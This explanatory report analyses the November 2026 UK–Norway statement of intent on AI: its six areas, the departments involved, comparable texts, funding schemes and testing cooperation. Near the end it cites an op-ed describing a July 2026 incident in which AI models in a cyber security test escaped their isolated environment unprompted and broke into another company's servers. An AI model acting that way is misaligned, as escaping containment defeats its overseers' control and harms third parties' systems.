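# The UK–Norway joint statement of intent on artificial intelligence (November 2026)

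## What the two ministers signed in Oslo

The United Kingdom and Norway signed a joint statement of intent on artificial intelligence (AI) in Oslo on 12 November 2026. The signatories were Kanishka Narayan, the British Minister for Artificial Intelligence, and Torgeir Micaelsen, the Norwegian Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance. A statement of intent records what governments mean to do without creating legal rights or duties. In this one, the ministers "committed to explore collaboration" in six areas, including data centres, military AI, the testing of AI models and international rules. The text is fewer than 800 words long. The Cabinet Office published it on the British government's website the same afternoon as *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

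The ministers met on the margins of the Atlantic Future Forum, a security conference that their two countries hosted on 11 and 12 November aboard HMS Prince of Wales, a British aircraft carrier then in port in Oslo. Representatives of 30 countries came, and more than 50 political, military and industry leaders and officials spoke, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Atlantic Future Forum 2026 Co-Hosts Statement* (2026). They discussed Russia, Ukraine, the security of the Arctic and the High North, the protection of critical infrastructure and Europe's defence industry. The co-hosts' closing statement mentions neither AI nor the signing. Despite the venue, the ministers' text is mostly a civilian agreement. Neither signatory is a defence minister, and military AI is one of the six areas it covers.

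### The ministers and their departments

Narayan has held his post since 20 July 2026. According to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, he is a joint minister in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. For the ten months before his appointment, he was a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists. He is the first British AI minister to attend cabinet, as The Next Web reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*.

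Micaelsen is newer to the job, having succeeded Karianne Tung in September 2026. He served under her as state secretary, a junior political post, in 2024 and 2025, then spent a year in the same rank at the finance ministry. On taking over, he told reporters that AI also has many negative sides and that the technology needs clear limits, according to *Micaelsen tar over Digitaliseringsdepartementet* on the Norwegian technology news site Digi.no. AI is only part of his job. *Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance Karianne Oldernes Tung*, the Norwegian government's page on his predecessor, lists the minister's responsibilities as IT and public administration policy, electronic communications, the state's policy as an employer, government buildings and several smaller matters. His ministry also supervises the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, according to the government's description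 of the ministry's departments. The agency houses AI Norway (KI-Norge), the national AI hub, which has a large part in the statement.

Micaelsen's ministry coordinates the work for Norway. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade coordinates it for the UK, although the Cabinet Office published the text. Neither department has publicly explained this split, but it is probably the result of a reorganisation four months earlier. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had handled AI until then. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), he moved three of its responsibilities to the Cabinet Office: AI strategy, public-sector adoption of AI, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. He also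 gave the Department for Business and Trade its present name and a wider brief for science and innovation.

Narayan's two portfolios are divided in the same way. For the business department, he covers AI policy, data infrastructure, semiconductors, robotics, the national computing resource for AI research, and the AI Growth Zones, areas the government has marked out for data centres. For the Cabinet Office, he covers the three tasks that Burnham moved there, a new AI Taskforce and, with the Treasury, an AI Economics Institute. Most of what the ministers listed in Oslo therefore belongs to the business department, which makes it a natural coordinator. There is also a recent precedent for publication by the Cabinet Office. The *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), from 13 October, came out under the Cabinet Office's name and Narayan's.

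The arrangement has a practical drawback, though, because the British coordinating department has no authority over UK AISI, the British partner for everything in the statement about testing AI models. It also does not lead on the use of AI by public bodies, which bears on the plan to host public computing, and it has no say over the Ministry of Defence. Below the prime minister, the obvious link on AI between the business department and the Cabinet Office is Narayan, who holds a post in both. Norway has less of a problem with testing, because its coordinating ministry supervises the agency that houses AI Norway. It has much the same problem in defence, where the Norwegian partner is a defence body.

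### The six areas

Four terms in the statement need explaining first.

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. A *public workload* is computing for a public body, such as running a health register or a tax system. *Advanced AI* refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, often called frontier models. The ministers did not define the term, and any definition would soon be out of date, because the most capable models become ordinary within a year or two. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might count how many of a set of computer systems a model can break into, or check whether it stops a task when told to.

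With those in hand, the ministers' six areas come to this:

1. On compute and hardware, the governments will look at how companies could host national computing resources and public workloads securely, and at how to demonstrate, deploy and sell new chips and other AI hardware from either country.
2. On defence, the British Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID) and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI will work more closely to find military uses of AI that the two countries could develop, test and adopt together.
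3. On AI security and testing, UK AISI and AI Norway will share good practice and exchange what they know about the abilities and risks of advanced AI, with the two national cyber security authorities, the British NCSC and the Norwegian NSM, as the channel for cyber security.
4. On international governance, the governments will talk more about how to make different countries' AI rules fit together, and will look for ways to support each other in international organisations, in technical standards and in helping other countries build expertise.
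5. On research and innovation policy, they will compare how each supports AI research and connects researchers, funding agencies and businesses.
6. On AI's convergence with other technologies, they will exchange views about what happens as AI combines with quantum technology, biotechnology and robotics.

The ministers named the cooperating bodies in only two of the six areas, defence and AI security. The last two areas call only for an exchange of experience or views, which a couple of meetings would satisfy. Compute comes first on the list and would probably cost the most to carry out, but the ministers named no agency, company, site or project for it. They set no budget or deadline for any of the six areas.

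Energy has no heading of its own, but it comes up throughout the statement. The ministers counted clean energy among the two countries' "complementary strengths", and in the defence area they listed energy alongside compute, technology and investment. They did not explain why, but the likely reasons are that data centres use a lot of electricity, Norway has plenty of hydropower, and the UK has the larger AI industry and the better-known testing institute.

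### The partnership behind the statement

Narayan and Micaelsen presented their text as an extension of the Strategic Partnership that the prime ministers Jonas Gahr Støre and Keir Starmer signed on 16 December 2024. They called AI "a new area of bilateral cooperation". The Norwegian government's 2024 *Joint Declaration on the Norwegian-UK Strategic Partnership* indeed does not mention AI, computing or digital technology. It covers defence, security, energy and the green transition, with shorter passages on trade, Ukraine, the Middle East and development aid.

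A few phrases in the 2024 text come close. The prime ministers agreed to share information about "malicious cyber activities" and disinformation, which overlaps with the cyber security work that NCSC and NSM are now to do. They wanted their armed forces to develop capabilities together, which could include AI-enabled systems. They also described skills and education as essential to a "resilient and innovative economy". In the 2026 statement, the ministers count innovation among the partnership's existing objectives, but that phrase is weak support for the claim. The 2024 text provides much stronger support for counting security and resilience.

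Under the 2024 declaration, senior officials and ministers meet every year to review the partnership's scope and priorities. The AI statement sets no timetable, and Narayan and Micaelsen agreed only to "remain in regular contact". The annual review could provide a fixed date for checking progress on AI if the two governments put AI on its agenda, but neither has announced that it will.

Støre and Starmer signed the 2024 declaration at Northern Lights, a plant near Bergen that receives and stores captured carbon dioxide. In *Strengthening Norway's strategic cooperation with the UK* (2024), from Norway's Office of the Prime Minister, Støre named defence and security, energy and the green transition as the two countries' shared interests. His office announced a renewed defence cooperation agreement, Norwegian participation in the UK's Carrier Strike Group (the warships that sail with a British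 aircraft carrier) and a Green Industrial Partnership, to follow in 2025.

The Green Industrial Partnership is relevant to AI because data centres need electricity. The prime ministers wanted it to cover future clean energy systems, clean energy supply chains, skills, raw materials and joint support for international climate goals. These topics don't include AI, but a plan to put British computing in Norwegian data centres, or the reverse, would soon raise questions about power supply that energy officials in both countries already discuss. Støre and Starmer discussed the partnership again when they met at 10 Downing Street in December 2025, according to the Norwegian government, and Støre listed technology alongside security and defence as something the two countries were investing in. The 2026 statement complements this partnership, the Lunna House Agreement on defence and a regular UK-Norway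 Security Dialogue.

The two prime ministers, Burnham and Støre, discussed AI in Liverpool on 27 September 2026, a little over six weeks before Narayan and Micaelsen signed the statement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Støre of Norway* (2026), they talked about the international cooperation that rapidly developing technology requires, and Burnham said the UK would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to continue the discussion on how to use AI for good. The account does not mention a planned AI agreement between the two countries.

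Norway had also issued a similar statement with Canada in March 2026, after Tung met Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on the sidelines of an AI summit in India in February. The *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), published by both governments, opens in nearly the same form as the Oslo text, with ministers who "met on the margins" of a larger event and then "articulated" the strength of their relationship. It also closes with the same promise of regular contact. Warm language and such promises seem to be standard in this kind of document, so their presence in the British-Norwegian text probably means little.

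### Announcements and press coverage

Both governments said little about the signing. The Cabinet Office published the text and signatures with a one-sentence summary and no comment from Narayan about what he hoped to gain. Norway's position reached an international audience through Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) cites Norway's government as saying that the two sides aim to follow the statement with a memorandum of understanding, a more detailed text about who will do what. The signed statement does not include this plan.

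Micaelsen's other announcements that week give a better idea of why he might want British help. A few days before the signing, he said in Copenhagen that the safety of frontier AI would be Norway's main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digitalisation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The day after the signing, his ministry announced an expert group to quickly assess what AI means for fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). Jørgenrud's *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* (2026) reported that the government was taking even the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to technology entirely out of control. A minister with those worries has an obvious use for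 an institute that already tests advanced models, though Micaelsen has not publicly tied the expert group to the British agreement.

Press coverage of the signing was thin, and some of it was imprecise. Apart from Xinhua's short report, there was a brief item in the telecoms trade publication Telecompaper, *Norway, UK plan to strengthen AI technology cooperation*, which misspelt Micaelsen's name, and a newsletter piece two days later, Teige's (2026) *Norway and Britain's AI Pact*. Teige wrote that the two countries had agreed to explore "joint testing" of AI, but the ministers used words of that kind only about defence. For UK AISI and AI Norway, they promised to share good practice on testing and to look for "other opportunities for practical cooperation", which could include joint tests but doesn't commit anyone to them. Xinhua wrote of plans to explore joint work on "international oversight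 of advanced AI systems", but the ministers had promised only a stronger dialogue on governance.

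## From a non-binding statement to an agreement that can be carried out

In their main promise, Narayan and Micaelsen "committed to explore collaboration" in "potential areas", so each government owes the other little more than an honest look at six topics. Either could study all six, decide that none is worth pursuing, and still have kept its word.

According to the closing paragraphs of the text published by the Cabinet Office, the statement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". So Norway couldn't take the UK to a tribunal for doing nothing, and a data centre company couldn't use the statement to demand a contract. The governments also call themselves "Participants", the word British officials use in non-binding texts, instead of "Parties", the word used in treaties.

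Cooperation also depends on each side's laws, policies and "available resources". The resource condition probably matters more in practice than the disclaimer about law. Governments are unlikely to sue each other over AI cooperation, but agencies are often short of staff, and under this condition any agency can turn down a request by citing its budget. The statement also does not affect either country's other international agreements. This matters most for Norway, which takes on much EU law through the European Economic Area (EEA) without being an EU member.

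The ministers set no budget or deadlines and named no report, test or project that must be completed. No one has to tell either parliament or the public what happened.

### How much each area asks

The six areas differ a lot in how much they ask of anyone. The table ranks them from the most demanding to the least.

| Area | Bodies named | What the ministers want | The least that would satisfy it |
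|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Taskforce RAID; Defence Centre for Data and AI | Find military uses of AI to develop, test and adopt together | A shared list of candidate projects |
| AI security and testing | UK AISI and AI Norway; NCSC and NSM | Share good practice and knowledge of advanced AI | A few working meetings between staff |
| Compute and hardware | None | Speed up cooperation on secure hosting; explore trials of new chips | A joint study |
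| International governance | None | More dialogue; find initiatives to support together | Consultation before some international meetings |
| Research and innovation | None | Exchange experience of policies | One meeting |
| AI with other technologies | None | Exchange views | One conversation |

Defence ranks first because the ministers described an end product, a capability that both armed forces use. Testing could reasonably rank above it, because staff could start sharing good practice next week, whereas the defence bodies have to find a project first. Compute would cost the most to carry out, but it ranks third because no particular body has to act on it.

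### The planned memorandum

Xinhua, citing Norway's government, reported that the next step is a memorandum of understanding (MoU). It gave no date, and no draft, timetable or list of topics is public, so the plan is best treated as unconfirmed.

If an MoU does follow, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Green Industrial Partnership* (2025) is a good recent model. The department signed this MoU with three Norwegian ministries in Oslo on 7 May 2025. It grew out of the strategic partnership that the prime ministers declared on 16 December 2024, so officials produced a detailed text in less than five months. It covers ten areas of work, from electricity trading to carbon storage, and the participants meet every year to review progress. The MoU runs for three years and renews automatically, and either side can leave with three months' notice.

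The memorandum is still non-binding, and the participants stated that nothing in it "will represent a commitment of financing". They also named no lead officials and set few tasks whose completion an outsider could check. Many of the ten items begin with phrases like "identifying opportunities" and "working collaboratively", which are barely firmer than the language of the AI statement. An AI memorandum on this model would add a yearly meeting and a way to withdraw, but not the money that the compute and research areas most need.

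Defence provides a second precedent. In February 2025 the two governments issued a *Joint Statement on Enhanced Defence Cooperation between Norway and the United Kingdom* (Norwegian Ministry of Defence, 2025). According to the subtitle of the UK Government's version, the purpose was to "kickstart work towards a deep, ambitious defence agreement". That agreement dates from 28 November, about nine months later (Norwegian Government, 2025). It covers all the armed services and builds on narrower arrangements from the same year, including one on satellite communications.

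The two governments would sign an AI memorandum in early April 2027 if they moved at the pace of the green partnership, or in late August if they moved at the pace of the defence agreement. Two cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and both had an advantage that the AI statement lacks, because the governments had announced at the start that a further agreement would come. Still, if neither government has published anything by the autumn of 2027, the AI work will be slower than both precedents.

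### Turning the text into work

Officials need more than a signed memorandum. Six steps would turn the statement into work that people can do and others can check.

1. Each government names a lead official for every area. The British business department most needs a known person in UK AISI and in the Ministry of Defence, because it cannot instruct either.
2. Officials write the MoU and decide how many texts they want. A single detailed text for all six areas would have to wait for the slowest. A short general text with an annex for each area is probably better, because officials could finish the annex on testing while the one on compute is still in dispute.
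3. They agree on rules for sensitive information. The UK and Canada can use the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Norway is not a member. Both countries belong to NATO, which has rules for military secrets, but an AI company's confidential details about an unreleased model are a different kind of secret.
4. Someone finds money. Since the model MoU rules out any commitment of finance, the funds will probably have to come from budgets that the agencies already control.
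5. The lead officials write a work plan with a few tasks, each with an owner and a date. The UK and the United States did a little of this in their 2024 agreement on AI safety. As the IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI* reported, their institutes intended to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Anyone could later ask whether that test took place.
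6. Ministers set a review date. The yearly review of the strategic partnership is the obvious choice.

The two governments could name officials and draft a work plan now, since neither step needs a signature. Waiting for the memorandum would waste months and leave its drafters unsure what the agencies want from each other.

### Research and innovation

In the fifth area, the ministers want to exchange "experience and perspective" on policies that support AI research, and to connect researchers, funding agencies and businesses. They want this work to draw on the UK's Industrial Strategy and Norway's industrial policy priorities. This is a surprisingly modest aim, because the two countries already have some of their most usable arrangements in research. According to the UK Science and Innovation Network, the UK is Norway's main research partner in Europe and second only to the United States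 worldwide. Both countries also take part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

The most useful arrangement is a 2022 agreement called Money Follows Cooperation, between UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public research funder, and the Research Council of Norway. It lets a researcher in one country join a project led from the other, and the project leader's funder pays for both. UKRI's *Collaborate with researchers in Norway* limits the Norwegian share to 30% of a project's full cost, while the Research Council of Norway's *How does the ‘Money Follows Cooperation’ model work?* allows a British partner up to 50% of the budget.

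AI researchers can use this agreement today, but some of its rules suit their work badly. UKRI will not fund any item of equipment worth more than £10,000 for a Norwegian partner, which rules out most serious AI hardware. It also expects British applicants to use large British facilities where possible, so a British team that wanted time on Olivia, Norway's new supercomputer, would have to explain why a British machine wouldn't do. Olivia has 17 times Norway's previous computing capacity, according to the Norwegian Government's *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, a speech to Japanese companies. The ministers want the two countries to share more compute, so it seems odd that a British funder's rules discourage it.

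Businesses have a bigger problem, because the agreement includes only five of UKRI's seven research councils and does not include Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds companies. The ministers want to connect businesses with researchers and funders, but the main existing scheme offers no obvious way to do this, at least on the British side. Extending the agreement to Innovate UK would be a modest change and more useful than several policy meetings.

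A newer agreement covers research and higher education. Sigrun Aasland, Norway's minister for research and higher education, and Jacqui Smith, the British skills minister, signed the MoU at the Department for Education in London in 2026, according to Durham University's *North Sea University Partnership builds momentum* (2026). Its aims include more movement of students and staff and closer ties between universities and with industry, according to the North Sea University Partnership's *Agreement Signed to Increase Knowledge Cooperation with the United Kingdom*. The UK's return to the Erasmus+ exchange programme in January 2027 should make it easier for students and staff to move between the two countries.

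That summary comes from a partnership of four British and four Norwegian universities, led by Durham and Bergen. Its leaders met UKRI, the Norwegian energy company Equinor and others in London on 12 June, shortly after the signing. According to the North Sea University Partnership's *North Sea Universities Deepen UK–Norway Collaboration in London* (2026), they discussed research and innovation, the Arctic, security and defence, energy, resilience and health. The list does not include AI, although it could come up under most of those topics.

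Narayan and Micaelsen did not include the education MoU or Money Follows Cooperation in their list of agreements that the statement complements. This may be an oversight, but it points to a practical difficulty. Three pairs of bodies can now claim a role in UK–Norway research: the two education ministries, the two research funders, and the two ministries coordinating the AI work. The Research Council of Norway answers to the education ministry, so Micaelsen cannot direct it.

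The easiest solution would be to copy what the UK did with Sweden. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK-Sweden Memorandum of Understanding for cooperation in research and innovation* (2025) runs for five years and has an annex of priorities for 2025 and 2026, including AI. Like the green partnership, the annex commits nobody to spend anything, but it does make two embassy teams responsible for bringing researchers and funders together once a year. The British and Norwegian education ministries could add a similar annex on AI to their own MoU.

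A first meeting could build on existing research links. Norway has six AI research centres, and the Research Council of Norway lists University College London and Cambridge among the partners of one of them. AI Norway's parent agency is also among the centres' partners. A funding call that names both AI and the other country, or a change to the equipment rule, would be good evidence of progress, unlike a press release about a "productive exchange".

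### A hypothetical joint research call

Suppose each government put £2 million into a joint call for AI research, enough in total to fund eight projects of £500,000. Neither government has proposed such a call, but working through the example shows how many decisions they would have to make to go from exchanging experience to awarding grants.

The first decision is how to divide the costs. If each funder pays only its own country's researchers, both pots are fully spent when every project splits its budget evenly, at £250,000 a side, but real projects rarely do. If the British share is typically 60%, each project takes £300,000 from the British pot and £200,000 from the Norwegian one. After six projects, the British pot has £200,000 left, too little for a seventh, and the Norwegian pot has £800,000, so a quarter of the total goes unspent.

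A common pot avoids this, but it means that each country's money may pay salaries in the other. Money Follows Cooperation already allows that, within limits. Suppose each funder sets aside £2 million to pay for four projects led from its own country. Leaving aside UKRI's rules on overheads, up to £150,000 of each British-led project could go to Norway and up to £250,000 of each Norwegian-led project could go to the UK. If the projects used both limits in full, British researchers would receive £2.4 million and Norwegian researchers £1.6 million, even though the two funders had contributed equally. Norway's government might accept this, but its officials should know about the imbalance before they agree.

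The next choice is who selects the winning projects. Under the existing agreement, each funder judges applications on its own, and UKRI gives foreign funders no direct part in its decisions. The result would in effect be two national calls under one name. UKRI has a different arrangement with FNR, Luxembourg's national research fund, in which UKRI evaluates the projects and proposes a funding decision on behalf of both. FNR's experts take part in the review, according to the University of Oxford. That arrangement also rests on a statement of intent, but the two funders signed it themselves, and they control the money and know how to run a competition.

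The other decisions are smaller but still need an owner:

- The topic. "AI" is far too broad for eight projects, and a call on the safety of advanced AI would attract different applicants from one on industrial uses.
- Who can apply, and in particular whether companies can receive money or only join as unpaid partners.
- Access to compute, which could easily use up much of a £500,000 grant.
- Rules on data, intellectual property and research security, meaning protection against theft or misuse of the work.
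- The cost of running the call. If this takes even 5% of the total, £3.8 million remains, enough for only seven full projects.
- Dates for opening, deciding and reporting.

The ministers settled none of this in Oslo. They said that funding agencies and businesses should be connected, which neither requires nor rules out a joint call. The two funders could run a call with separate national funds without waiting for an MoU. A single joint competition would need an agreement between the funders, then an application period and peer review, so the first grants would probably be at least a year away.

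### AI combined with other technologies

The sixth area, on AI's convergence with quantum technology, biotechnology and robotics, is the weakest. The ministers want an exchange of views on what this convergence means for innovation, safety, security and international governance, but they didn't say who should take part or what to do with the views.

Leading Norwegian companies have gone further on part of this subject. In NHO's *Intensjonserklæring*, a declaration of intent with Norway's main employers' organisation, they promised to cooperate on AI and quantum research. They planned five initiatives, with details to follow in the first half of 2026. The first was to build strong positions in industrial AI, using what Norwegian firms know about fields such as energy and defence. The companies also wanted to explore closer cooperation with other Nordic countries. They worried that a few countries,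 and a few very large firms within them, control too many critical technologies. British quantum and AI companies could be alternative suppliers, though relying on them might just create another foreign dependency.

To get something useful from this area, officials should choose one technology to combine with AI. Biotechnology is probably the best candidate, since Norway's government already takes the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons seriously. British and Norwegian specialists could compare what they know about how far AI models help someone design or produce a dangerous organism, and what laboratories and suppliers can do about it. Quantum technology and robotics would fit better into other bodies' existing work, for example on encryption and military drones.

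Money Follows Cooperation also leaves out the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, one of two research councils outside the scheme and the obvious British funder for many projects that combine AI with biology. The Medical Research Council is in the scheme and could cover some of these projects.

This area is also the easiest to forget, because nobody would notice if it lapsed. At a minimum, a dated meeting with a named topic would show that work is continuing. A short joint paper on one risk, published or at least circulated to both governments, would be much better.

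### How other countries' texts compare

Britain has signed several AI documents this year, including the *Joint Declaration of Intent* on defence with Ukraine (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Three others are useful to compare with the Oslo statement.

The most similar document is the Canada–Norway statement of March 2026, published by the Government of Canada. Its ministers also "committed to explore collaboration in the following potential areas". It lists five areas, including access to compute, frontier models and quantum research, but doesn't name partner agencies for any of them. The ministers did add one specific question, whether Norway should join the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a group founded by Canada and Germany to reduce dependence on outside technology suppliers. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Norway collaborating with Canada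 on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026), Norway was still considering it, with no date for a decision. But because the question has a yes or no answer, it is easier to follow up than most of what the ministers wrote in Oslo.

The UK–Germany statement is narrower and firmer. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the governments wrote that they "will" share good practice on evaluation, align research priorities and exchange expertise. They named two British bodies and three German ones. Germany's minister, Karsten Wildberger, also said the cooperation respects the powers of the EU AI Office, which oversees parts of the EU's AI law. The UK–Norway text has no equivalent passage, only the general line about other international agreements.

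The third text is the UK–Canada partnership that the Cabinet Office announced on 13 October 2026. Its priorities are common standards for AI security, better information-sharing, and technical cooperation between the two countries' institutes. Most of it uses "will" too, but the governments promised only to explore the two most demanding items, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

| Text | Main verb | Scope | Agencies named | Budget or deadline |
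|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada–Norway, March 2026 | "committed to explore" | Five broad areas | None | None |
| UK–Germany, 2026 | "will" | AI safety and security | Both countries' institutes, plus ministries | None |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | "will", with some "exploring" | AI security | Both countries' institutes | None |
| UK–Norway, November 2026 | "committed to explore" | Six broad areas | Six bodies, in two areas | None |

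The Oslo statement uses vague verbs, like the Canada–Norway text, but for defence and testing it names partners, like the German text. Firmer verbs may not matter much, since "will" creates no legal duty either. Named partners probably matter more, because a named agency has staff who can contact their counterparts. But names can go out of date quickly. The German text gives a central role to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ceased to exist in July.

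Norway also has to compete with Germany and Canada for UK AISI's limited time. UK AISI is the British partner in all three countries' texts, and none of them sets aside extra money for it. Canada and Germany both have institutes that can offer something in return. AI Norway will need to know what it can offer, or UK AISI may give its time to other partners.

### Do texts like this lead anywhere?

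Sceptics can easily argue that a non-binding statement gives ministers something to announce without committing them to anything. Without a budget or deadline, no one can tell whether the governments have failed, and the ministers have often left their posts by the time anyone asks about results. Karianne Tung, for example, left office six months after the Canada–Norway statement came out.

The record of the first UK–Canada partnership lends this some support. In May 2024, the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* set out the two countries' intent to deepen collaboration on AI safety, including between their institutes. When the Cabinet Office announced the renewal almost two and a half years later, it did not credit the original partnership with any joint tests, published studies or staff exchanges. It mentioned a joint call in June 2026 for organisations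 to act on AI-related cyber risks, but that came through the Five Eyes. It also mentioned a growth and innovation partnership from 2025, which is a separate agreement.

This evidence is limited because it comes from a short press release rather than an evaluation, and institutes that work on dangerous capabilities have good reasons not to disclose everything they share. Both institutes also belong to a wider international network and may have done joint work there that isn't credited to the bilateral partnership. The renewal suggests that officials found the first version worth continuing. But if the partnership had produced a clear success that the governments could talk about, they would probably have mentioned it when announcing the renewal. It seems most likely that the partnership kept the two institutes in touch and produced little that outsiders can see.

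Defenders of statements of intent stress that they are faster than treaties. Lawyers need time to negotiate a treaty, and the British government then generally has to lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. A treaty on AI could be obsolete before it came into force. A statement of intent lets agencies start talking at once and drop whatever turns out to be useless. It also gives officials a reason to spend time on a foreign partner, which is hard to justify in a busy agency without some sign of a minister's approval.

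The UK and Norway's history is the best evidence for this view. In December 2024, the Norwegian Government announced plans for a green industrial partnership and a renewed defence agreement with the UK, and both were in place within a year. This shows that the two governments can follow up a political declaration quickly when they have announced what comes next, though neither arrangement has necessarily achieved much in energy or defence.

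Money Follows Cooperation and the Luxembourg arrangement point to a second condition. In both, the bodies that signed or run the agreement also control a budget and have a routine process that foreign partners can join, so a researcher can apply without waiting for a minister to take an interest. The first UK–Canada partnership had capable institutes behind it, but the public record shows no specific task for them to complete.

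On this evidence, the sceptics are right about statements that stand alone but too pessimistic about those with a definite next step. The Oslo text falls between the two. Its defence and testing areas have named bodies that could begin now, without an MoU. Research has working funding schemes that the ministers overlooked. The other three areas have neither named bodies nor funding schemes, and are likely to produce meetings at most unless an MoU is signed or an agency decides to take them on.

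## Working together on testing advanced AI models

Work on testing could start sooner than work on any other part of the statement, because both agencies already exist and can compare how they test AI models without a contract, a building or a new law. According to the text the Cabinet Office published, UK AISI and AI Norway are to share good practice, exchange knowledge of advanced AI and look for further practical cooperation. Teige mentioned joint testing, but the agencies could do all of this without testing the same model.

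The UK and Norway are to share good practice in cyber security through NCSC and NSM. NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and helps organisations prevent and recover from cyberattacks. NSM, the Norwegian directorate for preventive security, supervises the protection of classified information and vital systems and runs Norway's national cyber security centre. Both agencies handle secrets daily and know which kinds of attack their countries already face.

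The ministers included NCSC and NSM in the promise about good practice, but not in the promise to exchange knowledge of what models can do. If UK AISI found that a new model could break into a widely used type of server, the finding would therefore go to AI Norway, a body set up to help people use AI, even though NSM needs to hear about such a cyber threat first. The four bodies should agree on a route for these warnings before they need one. The simplest rule would be for NCSC to send anything urgent to NSM, which would then decide what to pass on to AI Norway.

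### Two unequal partners

UK AISI has a long head start. It opened in November 2023 and grew out of a taskforce that the British government had given £100 million earlier that year. By the end of 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, some of them before release.

The chip company Nvidia has promised Britain computing power worth $250 million over five years for research on AI security, as Meese reported in *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (2026). Part of it is for safety tests of AI agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The gift is to British research in general, so UK AISI may not get all of it.

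The institute's access to models is less secure. None of the largest AI developers is British, so UK AISI depends on foreign companies, mostly American ones, to let it test their models. Meese also reported that President Donald Trump had barred American companies from testing their models at the institute, then reversed the ban in the same week as Nvidia's announcement. If that is right, the US government can cut off much of what UK AISI has to share with Norway.

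AI Norway was five months old when the ministers signed. The letter that ordered its creation, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025), tasked it with promoting responsible AI in the public and private sectors, guiding those who want to use AI, and hosting a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems with help from the authorities before selling them. The letter does not task it with testing advanced models. The Norwegian Government has told Japanese companies that AI Norway exists to help organisations that do not know where to start. In Regjeringen.no's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, the government described AI Norway as one part of a national system for AI governance. The Norwegian Communications Authority coordinates supervision of the AI market, so AI Norway would probably depend on goodwill to obtain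 an unreleased model.

AI Norway's director, Hans Christian Holte, doesn't plan to make it large. In an interview for Kragh's *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use* (2026), he said it would grow gradually, work through others and rely on academia for knowledge of AI's opportunities and threats. Its parent agency has about 400 employees, according to a profile on the event site b2match, but their work ranges from running shared digital services to promoting plain language in government.

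According to Nichele (2026), in *En trygg KI-modell er ikke et trygt samfunn*, the Norwegian government has proposed 45 million kroner for AI Norway in 2027, including 30 million for security and model evaluation. The proposal would also give it a wider security mandate and a role in international cooperation. The 30 million is worth $3 million at about ten kroner to the dollar, while Nvidia's gift to Britain includes compute worth $50 million a year.

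Ruud (2026), in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, called this rather a lot to ask of a small organisation. Ruud, who runs the company PowerAI, reads the budget proposal as a mixed model, in which AI Norway tests some models itself and takes other methods, tools and assessments from abroad. The British agreement fits that plan well. But Ruud also asked which part of the job Norway needs to do itself, and neither government has answered that. Holte also has to get more people to use AI while judging how risky it is, and these two tasks could conflict if a popular product does badly in a test. It would help if AI Norway promised in advance to publish its methods along with its advice.

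Some of Norway's ability to test AI models lies outside AI Norway. According to *State of AI in Norway. "Evaluation is what makes us robust"*, from the research organisation Simula, its Centre for AI Security and Safety tested 21 language models in Norwegian situations for a report it launched in August 2026. The situations involved services such as the welfare agency NAV and the login system BankID, and UK AISI has little reason to write tests like these. Holte sat on the panel that discussed the report. A contract with Simula would probably give AI Norway a testing team faster than hiring one.

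### Is Norway behind on AI safety?

In *OpenAI-modell var på rømmen. Nå må Norge våkne på KI-sikkerhet*, Johansson (2026) and co-author Kristian Wold argue that Norway trails the international discussion of AI safety. Wold is a doctoral candidate in AI at OsloMet, and both sit on the board of the organisation Tryggere KI ("Safer AI"). They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models in a cyber security test broke out of their isolated environment, unprompted, and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wold and Johansson call the incident a warning shot that should wake Norway up, and argue that countries will eventually have to coordinate on AI safety.

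The record up to then mostly supports them. UK AISI had been testing models for more than two and a half years, while AI Norway had opened in June with no instruction to test anything. Simula ranked Norway third in the world for the spread of AI in the workforce, at 46.4%, so the country relies heavily on models its government has hardly examined.

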